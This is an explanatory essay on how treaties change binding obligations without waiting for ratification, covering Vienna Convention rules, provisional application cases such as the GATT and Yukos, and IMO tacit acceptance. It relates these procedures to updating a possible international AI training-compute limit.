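# Treaty procedures that change binding obligations without waiting for ratification

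## How treaty obligations change and where the time goes

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law; a multilateral treaty has at least three parties. Most multilateral treaties change slowly because, after negotiators agree on new wording, each government still has to formally accept it, often after taking it to a parliament. Until a government does so, it usually stays bound by the old wording. Since the 1940s, states have built ways around this delay into treaties on shipping, aviation, the ozone layer, infectious disease and chemical weapons. They sometimes apply a treaty before it is in force, treat silence as consent, or allow a council or a majority vote to set limits for all parties.

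These procedures matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because states might one day agree on a training-compute limit, a cap on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers may use to train a model. The limit could go out of date within months, and if changing it took several years, states would spend most of that time enforcing the wrong number.

### From a draft to a binding rule

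Negotiation ends with adoption, the decision that fixes the text. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for this step and the later ones. All the states that drew up a text must consent to its adoption, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule.

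Adopting a treaty does not oblige a state to carry it out, and for most multilateral treaties, signing it does not either. A state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it takes on the treaty's obligations only through ratification, its formal consent to be bound. Lawyers use "ratification" for both a domestic act, such as a parliamentary vote, and an international one. In the international act, the government sends a document signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister to the depositary, the official or body that keeps the treaty's records and notifies the parties of changes. Only this act binds the state towards other states. Many treaties call it "acceptance" or "approval", with the same legal effect. There is generally no time limit for ratifying a treaty after signing it, according to the United Nations handbook for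 treaty officials.

A treaty becomes legally binding on the date it enters into force. Negotiators normally set that date a short time after a certain number of states have ratified. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for example, required 60 ratifications and then a wait of roughly two to three months. If a treaty has no provision on entry into force, every negotiating state has to consent first. The Vienna Convention itself entered into force in January 1980, more than ten years after a conference adopted it in May 1969.

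### The default rules for amendments

Legally, an amendment to a treaty is a second agreement that changes the first. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement, and that agreement is subject to the same rules on adoption, consent and entry into force as the original. The parties must therefore repeat the whole process, including ratification.

Under the procedure in Article 40, whoever proposes an amendment for all the parties must notify all of them, and each has the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. The central rule, in the fourth paragraph, is that an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. The old text continues to apply between a state that has accepted the amendment and one that has not. A state that joins the treaty later becomes a party to the new text in its dealings with the accepting states and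 to the old text in its dealings with the rest, unless it indicates otherwise.

Article 41 allows two or more parties to modify a treaty among themselves if the treaty provides for this, or if the treaty does not prohibit the change and the change neither affects the other parties' rights and duties nor undermines the treaty's purpose. They must tell the other parties what they intend. This suits a few willing states that want a stricter rule, but the new rule does not bind a state that prefers the old one.

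When an amendment binds only the states that accept it, the result can be absurd. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child adopted an amendment that enlarged its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. It entered into force in 2002, after two thirds of the parties had accepted it, and by its terms it bound only those states. Read literally, this meant the same committee would have eighteen members for some countries and ten for others. According to the United Nations handbook on the closing clauses of treaties, the parties treated the change as binding on everyone.

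These rules apply only by default, because Article 40 begins "Unless the treaty otherwise provides". Every procedure that avoids ratification depends on this exception. States can agree in the original treaty, which they ratify, that later changes will bind them through an easier procedure.

### Four intervals

Update time runs from the formal proposal of a change to the date the changed obligation binds. It divides into four consecutive intervals. Notice runs from the proposal to the meeting that will decide on it. Adoption is the time the deciding body takes to settle the text and vote. During the acceptance period, states accept the change or, under some treaties, object to it. The wait is a fixed delay from the end of that period until the change binds.

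The clauses that the United Nations reprints in its handbook differ a great deal in how they fill these intervals.

| What the parties want to change | Notice | Adoption | Acceptance or objection | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1985 ozone convention | At least six months | Consensus, or failing that three quarters of those voting | No time limit; three quarters of the parties must accept | 90 days |
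| Descriptive annexes to the Kyoto Protocol | At least six months | Consensus, or failing that three quarters of those voting | Six months in which a party may refuse | None |
| Vehicle regulations under a 1958 agreement | None | No vote | Three months; a single objection defeats the change | Two months |
| Technical provisions of the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty | Up to about 90 days of review | Recommendation by an executive council | 90 days; an objection sends the matter to the full conference | 180 days, unless the council or the conference sets another period |

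The vehicle clause could produce a binding change about five months after the depositary sent out a proposal. The test-ban procedure would take about a year if nobody objected, but states have not been able to use it because the treaty is still not in force. The ozone convention's fixed periods add up to nine months, but the total time can't be known in advance because there is no limit on the time for acceptance.

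The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, shows how long that open-ended interval can last. Its six-month procedure covers lists, forms and similar descriptive material, but changes to the annexes that name the greenhouse gases and set each country's emission limit take effect only after enough states have formally accepted them. On 8 December 2012 the parties adopted the Doha Amendment, which set a second round of commitments. According to the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat, it needed 144 acceptances and then 90 days. Nigeria supplied the 144th in October 2020, hours before the last useful date, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, one day before it was due to expire. With the minimum six months' notice included, acceptance took more than nine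 tenths of the update time.

Doha was an extreme case, partly because of climate politics. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement to simplify customs procedures took less time, but still needed 27 months, even though members had approved it unanimously. They opened the amendment for acceptance on 27 November 2014, and it entered into force on 22 February 2017, when two thirds of the 164 members had accepted it, according to the Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *Ratifications List*. A later WTO agreement, on subsidies that encourage overfishing, took longer. Members adopted it in June 2022 and reached the required 111 acceptances on 15 September 2025, the Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) reported. Only the members that had accepted it then began to apply it, as China's commerce ministry noted in MOFCOM's *WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies Enters into Force* (2025).

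Governments can take years to accept a treaty they have already agreed on. *3000 days and still counting* (Larouche-Maltais and Abdellatif, 2023) examines how long each WTO member took to accept the customs agreement. Hong Kong needed 11 days and the United States 57. Developed countries averaged 359 days, developing countries 832 and the least developed 1,278. These averages slightly understate the delay because they exclude seven members that had still not accepted. The cost of compliance is a poor explanation, since rich members accepted faster even though they had to comply in full from the start, while poorer members could choose their own dates for carrying out most of the measures. Politically unstable members tended to take longer. It made no significant difference whether a country has to write treaties into domestic statutes before they take effect. From experience of advising governments,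 Larouche-Maltais and Abdellatif also point to short-staffed ministries, a change of minister, and parliamentarians who had never heard of the subject.

So a good part of the delay comes from backlog and involves little opposition. Under explicit acceptance, a government that is too busy to act has the same effect on the count as one that opposes the change. According to the United Nations, where a clause requires acceptance by a proportion of the parties, the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, uses the number of parties at the time of the count, not the number at adoption. States that join the treaty in the meantime can therefore raise the number of acceptances needed.

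The main families of faster procedures attack different intervals:

- Provisional application means applying a treaty, or part of it, before it is in force for the state concerned. States that use it start after adoption, or after signature, while the acceptance period runs on in the background.
- Tacit acceptance puts an end date on the acceptance period: an adopted change counts as accepted unless enough states object by a deadline. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, turned to it after early amendments that needed explicit acceptance never took effect.
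- Standard-setting by a council mainly shortens adoption, because a small body that meets often can vote without a conference of all the parties. It usually comes with a deadline for objections, which limits the acceptance period too.
- Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, the agreement on ozone-depleting substances, remove the acceptance period altogether. After the vote there is only the wait.

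None of these procedures shortens the time before the formal proposal, which can be far longer than the rest of the process. The fisheries agreement took more than 20 years to negotiate.

### Blocking a change and escaping it

A state that dislikes a proposed change may be able to block it for every party, or only to exempt itself while the others go ahead. Lawyers call the second power an opt-out when the state must notify an objection, a rejection or a difference to use it. Under the Vienna default, a state that does nothing is exempt from the change.

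Treaties combine the power to block a change and the power to opt out of it in different ways. Under the 1958 vehicle agreement, one objection from a country that applied the regulation blocked the amendment for everybody. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a party outvoted on a change to a descriptive annex can opt out by writing to the depositary within six months, but it cannot stop the change for the others. Parties to the Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals, can add substances to its list only by consensus, so any party can block an addition. Once adopted, an addition binds all parties on the date they chose, with no acceptance period.

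Under the test-ban treaty, an amendment to the main text is adopted if a majority of all the parties votes for it and none votes against it. It binds every party 30 days after all the states that voted for it have ratified it. A state that abstains can therefore be bound without ratifying, because voting against the amendment was its only chance to refuse.

Governments accept short deadlines more readily if they can individually opt out of a change, but opt-outs leave parties to the same treaty with different obligations. A treaty with six members has 15 pairs of states with obligations to each other. If one member stays out of an amendment, the old text still governs five of those pairs; if two stay out, it governs nine. Counting pairs treats all states as equal, so it understates the damage when the state that opts out is the one whose conduct the amendment was meant to change. Obligations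 have diverged in this way to some extent under the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants. When the parties had added 20 substances to the original 12, Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven.

### How 691 environmental treaties handle amendment

The best evidence on how often states choose each combination is a survey of 691 multilateral environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. Two political scientists took most of them from an existing database and read all 691 for clauses on changing the main text or annexes. They found such clauses in 335, a little under half. Some treaties have one rule for the main text and another for the annexes, so the 335 treaties contain 491 separate procedures.

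For each procedure, the researchers recorded how parties adopt a change, what brings it into force, and which parties it then covers. Their coding allowed 124 combinations, and the treaties used 52 of them. The researchers then grouped combinations that left states with similar powers into four types.

| Type | Can one state block? | Can one state escape? | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
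|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Yes | Has no need to | About a third | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Yes, at adoption | Yes | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft Majority | No | Yes | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard Majority | No | Only by leaving the treaty | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

Fifty-four percent of the procedures give every state a veto at some stage. Treaties with an amendment clause averaged 1.42 amendments, compared with 0.10 for those without.

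The table does not prove that majority voting makes treaties adaptable. Treaties with Soft Veto rules changed less often than those with Hard Veto rules, even though Soft Veto rules are looser. More than half of the procedures written specially for annexes are of the Soft Majority type, and parties expect from the start to revise an annex that lists species or chemicals. Demand for change may therefore explain much of the gap. The survey also counted amendments without measuring how long they took, so a treaty with several amendments in a decade could still have taken four years over each.

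Hard Majority procedures come closest to law-making without consent, though under some of them a state that rejects an amendment leaves the treaty rather than being bound by it. Under the International Tropical Timber Agreement, once enough producer and consumer countries have accepted an amendment, the remaining members must accept it within 90 days or lose their membership. Only 16 of the 491 procedures could keep a dissenting state in the treaty and bind it to an obligation it had refused. Most of those 16 concern minor matters, and where they covered more significant ones, the researchers found that the parties had never amended the treaty. The Montreal Protocol is an important exception, because its parties can adopt adjustments by majority vote that bind all of them.

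The survey found no trend over time in the mix of types, although amendment clauses of some sort went from being the exception to being the norm. In an earlier study, *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, Boockmann and Thurner (2002) coded 400 environmental treaties and supplementary texts and concluded that they had become less flexible since the 1970s. They argue that a country that has rebuilt an industry to comply with a treaty cannot recover the money, so it will resist rules that let others rewrite the terms later, and will resist more strongly the more the treaty demands. Neither study found states moving towards faster rules, and their results differ less than they seem to, because Boockmann and Thurner counted arbitration clauses as part of flexibility and the later survey did not.

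Voting rules only partly explain how often treaties change. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, tracked 371 environmental treaties and found that formal changes were more frequent when the treaty had strong institutions and when its drafters had planned for later revision. Changes were also more frequent when ratification of the original treaty had been disappointing or when many new members joined in a short time. They interpret this to mean that parties revise a treaty when they learn something they did not know when they negotiated it. The 1977 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon has never changed, although new modification techniques have appeared since.

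In the survey, treaties to which the United States or Russia is a party more often have Hard Veto procedures and less often Hard Majority ones. This is the survey's most awkward finding for anyone who hopes to bind large states quickly. The researchers suspect that powerful states refuse to let others amend their obligations because they do better in open bargaining than under a voting rule. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is consistent with this. Its amendments can bind a party that neither voted for them nor accepted them, but the three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, each kept a veto.

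The pattern is weak evidence of a cause, though. Hard Veto treaties are small, with a median of eight parties, and small groups have less reason to give up unanimity whoever belongs to them. China appears to favour Soft Majority rules, but this may only reflect the size of the treaties it signs, which average 102 parties against 67 for the other countries compared. The United States and Russia may likewise appear to favour vetoes because they join smaller treaties, and the comparison does not hold size or subject constant. Veto rules might also influence which treaties they join. If the two countries stay out of treaties that others can amend over their objection, the treaties they do join will have more vetoes even if neither government asked for one. The researchers present the link between power and vetoes as a hypothesis for later work to test. For the designer of a fast procedure, a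 major power that insists on a veto is as hard to bind by majority vote as one that declines to join without it.

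## Provisional application: treaties applied before they are in force

Provisional application lets a government choose to start applying treaty obligations before ratification. Because it overrules no government, even one that refuses to be outvoted by others may be willing to use it.

Provisional application removes the acceptance period and the fixed wait from the update time for the states that agree to it. Notice and adoption take as long as before, because states need a finished text to apply. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, explains in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021) that applying a treaty early cannot change its content. Provisional application therefore does not help states that still disagree about what a limit should be.

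### Article 25 and the 2021 Guide

The legal basis is Article 25 of the Vienna Convention. Under paragraph 1, states apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. Under paragraph 2, a state can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless the states have agreed on different terms.

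The article sets no time limit on provisional application, although its drafters considered one. The UN Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention* (2013) records two proposals. In 1956 Gerald Fitzmaurice, who was then preparing the Commission's draft, proposed that the obligation should lapse if final entry into force took unreasonably long or had clearly become improbable. In 1962 his successor, Humphrey Waldock, proposed that after an unreasonable delay any party could leave on six months' notice. The Commission never discussed the first proposal, and Waldock withdrew the second after other members expressed doubts.

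The Commission's Guide addresses much of what Article 25 leaves open. It is not binding, though most of its twelve guidelines describe existing law. The UN General Assembly took note of the Guide in its 2021 resolution *Provisional application of treaties* and underlined that states are free to use provisional application or not.

States usually agree to provisional application in the treaty itself. If the treaty has no such clause, they can conclude a separate treaty, or adopt a resolution at a conference or in an international organisation, provided that the resolution reflects the agreement of the states concerned. In exceptional cases, one state can declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally and the others can accept its declaration. According to the Commission, this acceptance must be express, and a lack of objections is not enough.

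Once provisional application begins, the treaty or the chosen part of it binds the states concerned, and a state that breaks it is responsible under international law as it would be for breaking a treaty in force. Provisional application differs from entry into force mainly in how a state can limit the obligation and how it can leave.

A state that has agreed to apply a treaty provisionally cannot later use its own statutes as an excuse for not doing so. It can challenge its consent only if the government gave it in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may consent. Negotiators who want domestic law to limit the obligation therefore have to write that limit into the agreement, and many do. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) ends with 50 clauses from existing treaties, including nine that illustrate limits derived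 from domestic law.

Provisional application normally ends when the treaty enters into force for the state concerned. A state can also end it by announcing that it will not become a party, or on other grounds, for example because another state has seriously breached the treaty. By default there is no fixed notice period. The Commission considered and rejected a rule like the Vienna Convention's, which requires twelve months' notice to leave a treaty that is in force and has no withdrawal clause, where it allows withdrawal at all. Some treaties set their own periods. Either side could end provisional application of the 2010 trade agreement between the European Union and South Korea from the first day of the month after giving notice, and a West African energy protocol requires 60 days' notice. Rights and duties that have already arisen remain after provisional application ends, unless the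 states have agreed otherwise.

Provisional application is established but uncommon. Mik's *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2022) cites a count of 1,783 treaties registered with the United Nations between 1946 and 2015 that allowed it, and 1,349 instances of its use. It also cites an estimate that states provisionally apply about 3% of the treaties registered each year. The great majority are bilateral, so states have much less experience using it for the kind of multilateral agreement that would regulate AI.

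### The GATT, 1948 to 1995

The best-known case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was applied provisionally for 48 years, although nobody had intended this. Governments meeting in Geneva in 1947 negotiated the agreement, which combined tariff cuts with a set of trade rules. Several delegations warned that bringing it fully into force might take a long time. On 30 October 1947 the governments drew up a short protocol under which eight of them, including the United States and the United Kingdom, would apply it provisionally from 1 January 1948, about two months after the text was final.

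The protocol, reprinted in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, required governments to apply the tariff cuts in full. They had to apply Part II, which covered matters such as discriminatory taxes, import quotas and subsidies, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". This exception let them start without first asking their legislatures to change the law. Any government could leave on 60 days' notice.

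These arrangements were meant to last only until a larger treaty, the charter of an International Trade Organization, replaced Part II, but the charter never entered into force. Countries that joined the GATT later did so on similar provisional terms, each with its own cut-off date for "existing" laws. The parties discussed moving to definitive application in 1955, 1965, 1977 and 1990, and in 1955 they agreed that a government could accept the GATT definitively and keep its exception. The GATT was still provisional when the WTO agreement entered into force on 1 January 1995, and the parties ended the old arrangements a year later.

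The exception led to decades of argument. In 1949 the chairman ruled that, for the original members, "existing" meant in force on 30 October 1947. A working party added that the exception covered only mandatory laws, those that left the executive no room to comply with the agreement. One such law, passed in Brazil in 1945, taxed imports more heavily than domestic goods. The working party found that the taxes broke the agreement's rule against discrimination, but that Brazil could keep them while it applied the GATT provisionally, because only its Congress could change the rates. When the parties later revised Part II, the exception also applied to the new wording. In 1989 a dispute panel on Norway's restrictions on imported apples and pears was still interpreting the clause's scope.

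Provisional application succeeded in starting the GATT quickly, and few governments ever left despite the short exit period. The GATT also shows that provisional application can remove the reason to ratify. Members already had the tariff cuts, and the protocol did not oblige them to ratify.

### Protocol 14 and the missing Russian ratification

By the early 2000s the European Court of Human Rights had far more applications than it could handle. Protocol 14, which opened for signature in May 2004, amended the European Convention on Human Rights to speed up the court's work. One change let a single judge reject a clearly inadmissible application, which had previously taken three judges. The protocol could enter into force only when all 47 parties to the Convention had ratified it, and by 2009 only Russia had not.

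On 12 May 2009, in Madrid, the parties agreed that any of them could accept certain parts of Protocol 14 provisionally by sending a declaration to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention. The declaration took effect on the first day of the next month, so a state that made one in late May could be using the new procedures in June. Nothing changed for states that made no declaration. According to the International Law Commission, Albania, Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom made declarations. Russia ratified in February 2010, and the whole protocol entered into force that June.

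The arrangement let willing states go ahead without binding the one that was holding out. This was possible because the reform could be applied country by country. The court could use a single judge for a complaint against Germany and keep the old procedure for a complaint against Russia, and neither state was worse off. A training-compute limit is harder to apply this way. A government that holds its own developers to a lower limit while a rival's developers continue under the old one may feel it has given something up, and may refuse to start until the rival does.

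The agreement did not come until five years after the protocol was opened for signature, and it operated for only about a year before the protocol's full entry into force made it unnecessary. A clause in the protocol allowing provisional application could have saved most of those five years.

### Syria's chemical weapons, 2013

On 14 September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, the Syrian government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention normally binds new members after 30 days, but Syria declared that it would apply it provisionally in the meantime.

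On 27 September the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, adopted a special timetable for Syria. Syria had to destroy its equipment for producing chemical weapons and filling munitions by 1 November and eliminate all its chemical weapons material in the first half of 2014. The UN Security Council endorsed the timetable the same day in Resolution 2118 and required Syria to comply. An OPCW team reached Damascus on 1 October and had been at work for two weeks when the Convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October.

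The legal basis was less secure than the speed suggests. The Convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators had not discussed the possibility. The OPCW's Director-General treated Syria's declaration as a "request" and had it forwarded to the other parties. The International Law Commission uses the episode as its example of a state starting provisional application by declaration, but it reports only that neither the parties nor the OPCW objected, which would not have been enough under the Commission's own later standard.

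In practice this hardly mattered, because the Security Council resolution bound Syria independently. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what provisional application can do by itself. Provisional application removed a 30-day wait for one country, under a treaty whose text had been settled for two decades. The timetable came from a bargain between the United States and Russia, backed by a military threat. The case does show that legal formalities need not delay inspections when the major powers want them to begin.

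### Yukos and the Energy Charter Treaty

In the Yukos cases, Russia spent years denying that it had ever been bound by the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investment in energy. Under Article 45, each signatory applies the treaty provisionally, but only to the extent that this is "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". A signatory could also opt out of provisional application altogether by making a declaration when it signed. Russia signed in December 1994 without making a declaration, and never ratified the treaty.

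Between 2003 and 2006 the Russian authorities issued tax demands of more than $24 billion to the oil company Yukos and auctioned its main production business, and Yukos went bankrupt. Three companies that together had held most of its shares argued that this was expropriation, and in 2004 they began arbitration against Russia under Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets an investor from one member state bring a claim against another. Russia replied, among other things, that Article 26 had never applied to it.

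The answer depended on what exactly had to conflict with Russian law. Three sets of judges gave three different answers.

| Decision | What must conflict with domestic law | Was Russia bound by the arbitration clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators, November 2009 | The principle of applying treaties provisionally | Yes |
| District Court of The Hague, April 2016 | The particular provision of the treaty | No |
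| Court of Appeal of The Hague, February 2020 | Provisional application of particular provisions, or of certain types of provision | Yes |

The arbitrators read the treaty to mean that a country whose law permits provisional application at all must apply the whole treaty. In July 2014, they awarded the shareholders just over $50 billion. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, since the arbitration had its legal seat in The Hague. It won in the first court, which held that provisional application of Article 26 was inconsistent with Russian law on arbitration, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Yukos the saga continues* explains.

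The appeal court reversed this. According to the summary of its reasoning by the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021), a state has to show that its law rules out applying a treaty provision, or provisions of that type, before ratification, not just that the provision conflicts with a domestic rule. Russia had not pointed to a law that did this. The appeal court added that Article 26 did not conflict with Russian law even on Russia's reading of the clause.

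The High Court of England and Wales gives the rest of the chronology in *Hulley v Russia* (2026). On 5 November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's objections about the treaty but held that the appeal court should have considered an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. A court in Amsterdam dismissed that allegation on 20 February 2024, and the Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025. *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (Wilts, 2025) reports that the judges confirmed Russia had raised the fraud argument too late. AP (2025) reported that the court called its decision "a definitive end" to the dispute over the awards.

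That ended the Dutch litigation, but the shareholders still have to collect the money. In March 2026 the High Court in London upheld their right to enforce the awards, by then worth more than $65 billion, according to Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026). Russia is appealing. According to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*, the English Court of Appeal has ordered Russia to provide nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost.

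It took 17 years, from 2004 to 2021, to get a final answer in the Dutch courts on whether a provisionally applied clause had bound Russia. An investor can wait that long for money, but a dispute about whether a state must observe a safety limit would be pointless long before then.

### Do the safeguards protect parliaments?

The main objection to provisional application is that it lets a government bind the country before parliament has consented. Mik lists Guatemala, Costa Rica, Cameroon, Greece, Uruguay, Canada and Colombia among the states that raised this objection while negotiating Article 25, arguing that provisional application was incompatible with national constitutions. The United States wanted to delete the article because it thought the text redundant and confusing. Mik sees provisional application as part of a wider trend in which formal consent to treaties matters less.

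Defenders of provisional application usually reply that governments do not have to use it, can make it subject to domestic law, and can easily end it. The International Law Commission says that it is not a means of bypassing domestic procedures. The strength of this reply depends on how well the safeguards have worked.

The domestic-law clause in the GATT worked as its drafters intended. Brazil could keep a tax law that broke the new trade rules unless its Congress chose to change it. The clause in the Energy Charter Treaty gave much less protection. Russia's parliament never approved the treaty, yet Russia owes more than $50 billion under it. The objection to provisional application was that it let governments act without parliament, and that objection still applies here. The Russian government arguably brought the debt on itself, since it could have opted out when it signed or stopped applying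 the treaty at any time before it moved against Yukos, but parliament could do neither by itself.

The right to leave has a similar weakness, and it works only for the future. Russia's notice in August 2009 that it would not become a party to the Energy Charter Treaty had no effect on claims already under way. Under Article 45, investments made while Russia was applying the treaty also keep their protection for another 20 years. Even without such a clause, a parliament that votes late may have little left to decide; Syria, for example, could not have got its destroyed equipment back by withdrawing.

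So the reply only partly answers the objection. A domestic-law clause protects a country's existing laws if its wording is clear enough for a court to apply, but it does not give parliament a say on the treaty.

Where the safeguards do work, they burden other states. The Brazilian taxes that the GATT exception protected fell on exporters in countries that had kept their own commitments. Each member had its own list of exempt laws, so Part II imposed different obligations in each country, and a trading partner might discover an exemption only when it complained. A right to leave at short notice creates a different uncertainty. If a government can drop a training-compute limit within a month or two, its rivals have to plan for that possibility, and they will be slower to make costly changes of their own, such as cancelling a data centre. By contrast, the Energy Charter Treaty's 20-year rule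 made Russia's promise more dependable for investors by making it much harder for Russia to get out.

Careful drafting can reduce the conflict. Several clauses in the International Law Commission's collection do this in different ways:

- Under a 2004 agreement between the United States and the Marshall Islands on intercepting weapons shipments, each side must tell the other immediately about any limits on its provisional application. Nobody has to wait for a court to find out what the other side is bound to do.
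- The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 allows provisional application of two articles only, those on prohibited exports and on assessing the risks of other exports. A state can start with these and leave the rest for its parliament.
- A 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining had an end date. Provisional application would stop on 16 November 1998 unless enough states, including at least five developed ones, had consented to be bound by then.

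An end date is probably the most useful for parliaments, because it stops governments from leaving the treaty provisional indefinitely, as they did with the GATT. But if ratification runs late, the obligation lapses on a known date, and states that expect this may hold back as the date approaches.

### Applying amendments provisionally

States can also apply amendments provisionally. Article 25 covers them in the same way as an original treaty, and Protocol 14 was an amending protocol. Countries along the Sava River in south-eastern Europe, for example, signed amendments to their framework agreement on 2 April 2004 and applied them from that day.

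An arms control example is closer to what an AI agreement would need. On 31 May 1996, the parties to the treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe agreed to change how it applied. The changes as a whole needed every party's approval, but certain sections applied provisionally from that day until 15 December 1996. This gave governments about six months to finish their domestic procedures.

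The seabed agreement went further, because it treated a state's silence as consent to provisional application. It rewrote the mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which several industrial countries had refused to accept. The General Assembly adopted the agreement on 28 July 1994. Any state that had consented to its adoption had to apply it provisionally from 16 November, in accordance with its national laws, unless it notified the depositary otherwise.

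An organisation's assembly can also try to apply an amendment provisionally by resolution. In 1997 the assembly of the World Tourism Organization did this with an amendment that gave the organisation's host country a permanent seat on its council, because too few members had approved it. This is convenient for a stalled amendment on an internal matter, but it would be riskier for a substantive limit, because the International Law Commission's guidelines require such a resolution to reflect the agreement of the states concerned. A majority could not use it to impose a new limit on the members it had outvoted unless they had already accepted a rule allowing this.

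With a clause modelled on the seabed agreement, states could adopt a new training-compute limit and begin to apply it within weeks, before ratification. They would still need to agree on the limit and repeat the process for every later change. A state that opposed the new limit would stay under the old one. If the clause required each state to opt in, as the Madrid agreement did, a state that neglected to send the letter opting in would also stay under the old limit.

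## Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

Under tacit acceptance, a government that sends no reply is bound by the new rule, whereas under explicit acceptance it would not be. States wrote tacit acceptance into the main shipping treaties in the early 1970s, after explicit acceptance had failed for almost a decade. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) still uses it, and its record shows how fast the procedure works and what happens when powerful states oppose a change.

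### The amendments that never took effect

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for building, equipping and operating merchant ships. Governments adopted the first version in 1914 and have replaced it several times. They meant to keep the 1960 version, which entered into force in May 1965, up to date with periodic amendments, and they adopted six sets between 1966 and 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the six received enough acceptances to enter into force.

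An amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties. IMO points out that this usually meant more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to enter into force, especially when the convention had many parties.

Governments gave up on amending the 1960 convention and adopted a new one on 1 November 1974. It contained the amendments that had not entered into force and a faster procedure for later changes. But the new treaty itself needed ratification by 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, and it did not enter into force until 25 May 1980. Fires on passenger ships had led IMO to adopt stricter fire rules in 1966, according to *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, a history published by the World Meteorological Organization. Those rules became binding under SOLAS about fourteen years later.

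### SOLAS Article VIII, step by step

Article VIII of the 1974 convention, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reprints, keeps explicit acceptance for changes to the articles and to the first chapter of the annex, which deals mainly with surveys and certificates. The rest of the annex holds the technical rules, and changes to it go through tacit acceptance:

1. A government sends its proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it to all IMO members and all parties at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
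2. The committee votes. Every party may take part, even one that does not belong to IMO. Adoption takes two thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present.
3. The Secretary-General sends the adopted text to the parties, which starts the objection period. It lasts two years unless the committee, again by two thirds, chooses another length. It cannot choose less than one year.
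4. The change fails for everybody if more than a third of the parties object in time, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted.
5. Six months later the change binds every party except those that objected and have not withdrawn their objection.

A third of the parties can also call for a special conference, which can adopt changes by the same two-thirds majority.

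The 1960 convention could already bind governments that stayed silent. Under its amendment clause, which i-law also reprints, an amendment accepted by two thirds of the parties took effect twelve months later for all parties except those that had declared that they did not accept it. The main change in 1974 was that silence began to count towards the acceptances needed for an amendment to take effect.

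The tonnage rule gives more weight to countries with large ship registries, such as Liberia and Panama. A few of them could block a change that nearly every other state supported. The rule protects the industry from standards opposed by the states responsible for most of its ships, but it also gives a veto to a group of states whose income depends on attracting shipowners.

Ships carry certificates that show they meet SOLAS standards, and foreign port inspectors normally accept them. If a government individually opts out of a change by objecting to it, the other parties no longer have to accept its ships' certificates on the matters that the change covers. France entered a reservation to this rule, declaring that it would not recognise its use against French ships. A government that only needs more time can instead give notice, before the change takes effect, that it is exempting itself for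 up to a year, or longer if the committee has allowed it. Other parties must still accept the certificates of a government that does this.

States have rarely used either option. I-law's list of SOLAS changes has more than 50 entries for 1981 to 2018. It shows one objection, by the United Kingdom in 1993 to rules adopted the year before on the structure and stability of ships. Egypt and Panama each appear once, with a delay of exactly one year.

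Two changes to SOLAS that governments adopted on 11 November 1988 illustrate how much time tacit acceptance can save. One, which introduced a new system of distress radio and satellite communications, entered into force by tacit acceptance on 1 February 1992. The other, a protocol that aligned the timing of ship surveys under different treaties, needed explicit acceptance by 15 states with half of the world's tonnage. Some years later 25 states had accepted it, but together they had only 26% of the tonnage, according to WMO. It entered into force in February 2000, eight years after the radio rules. Opposition is unlikely to explain the delay, because the protocol saved money for both shipowners and governments.

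### MARPOL's shorter periods

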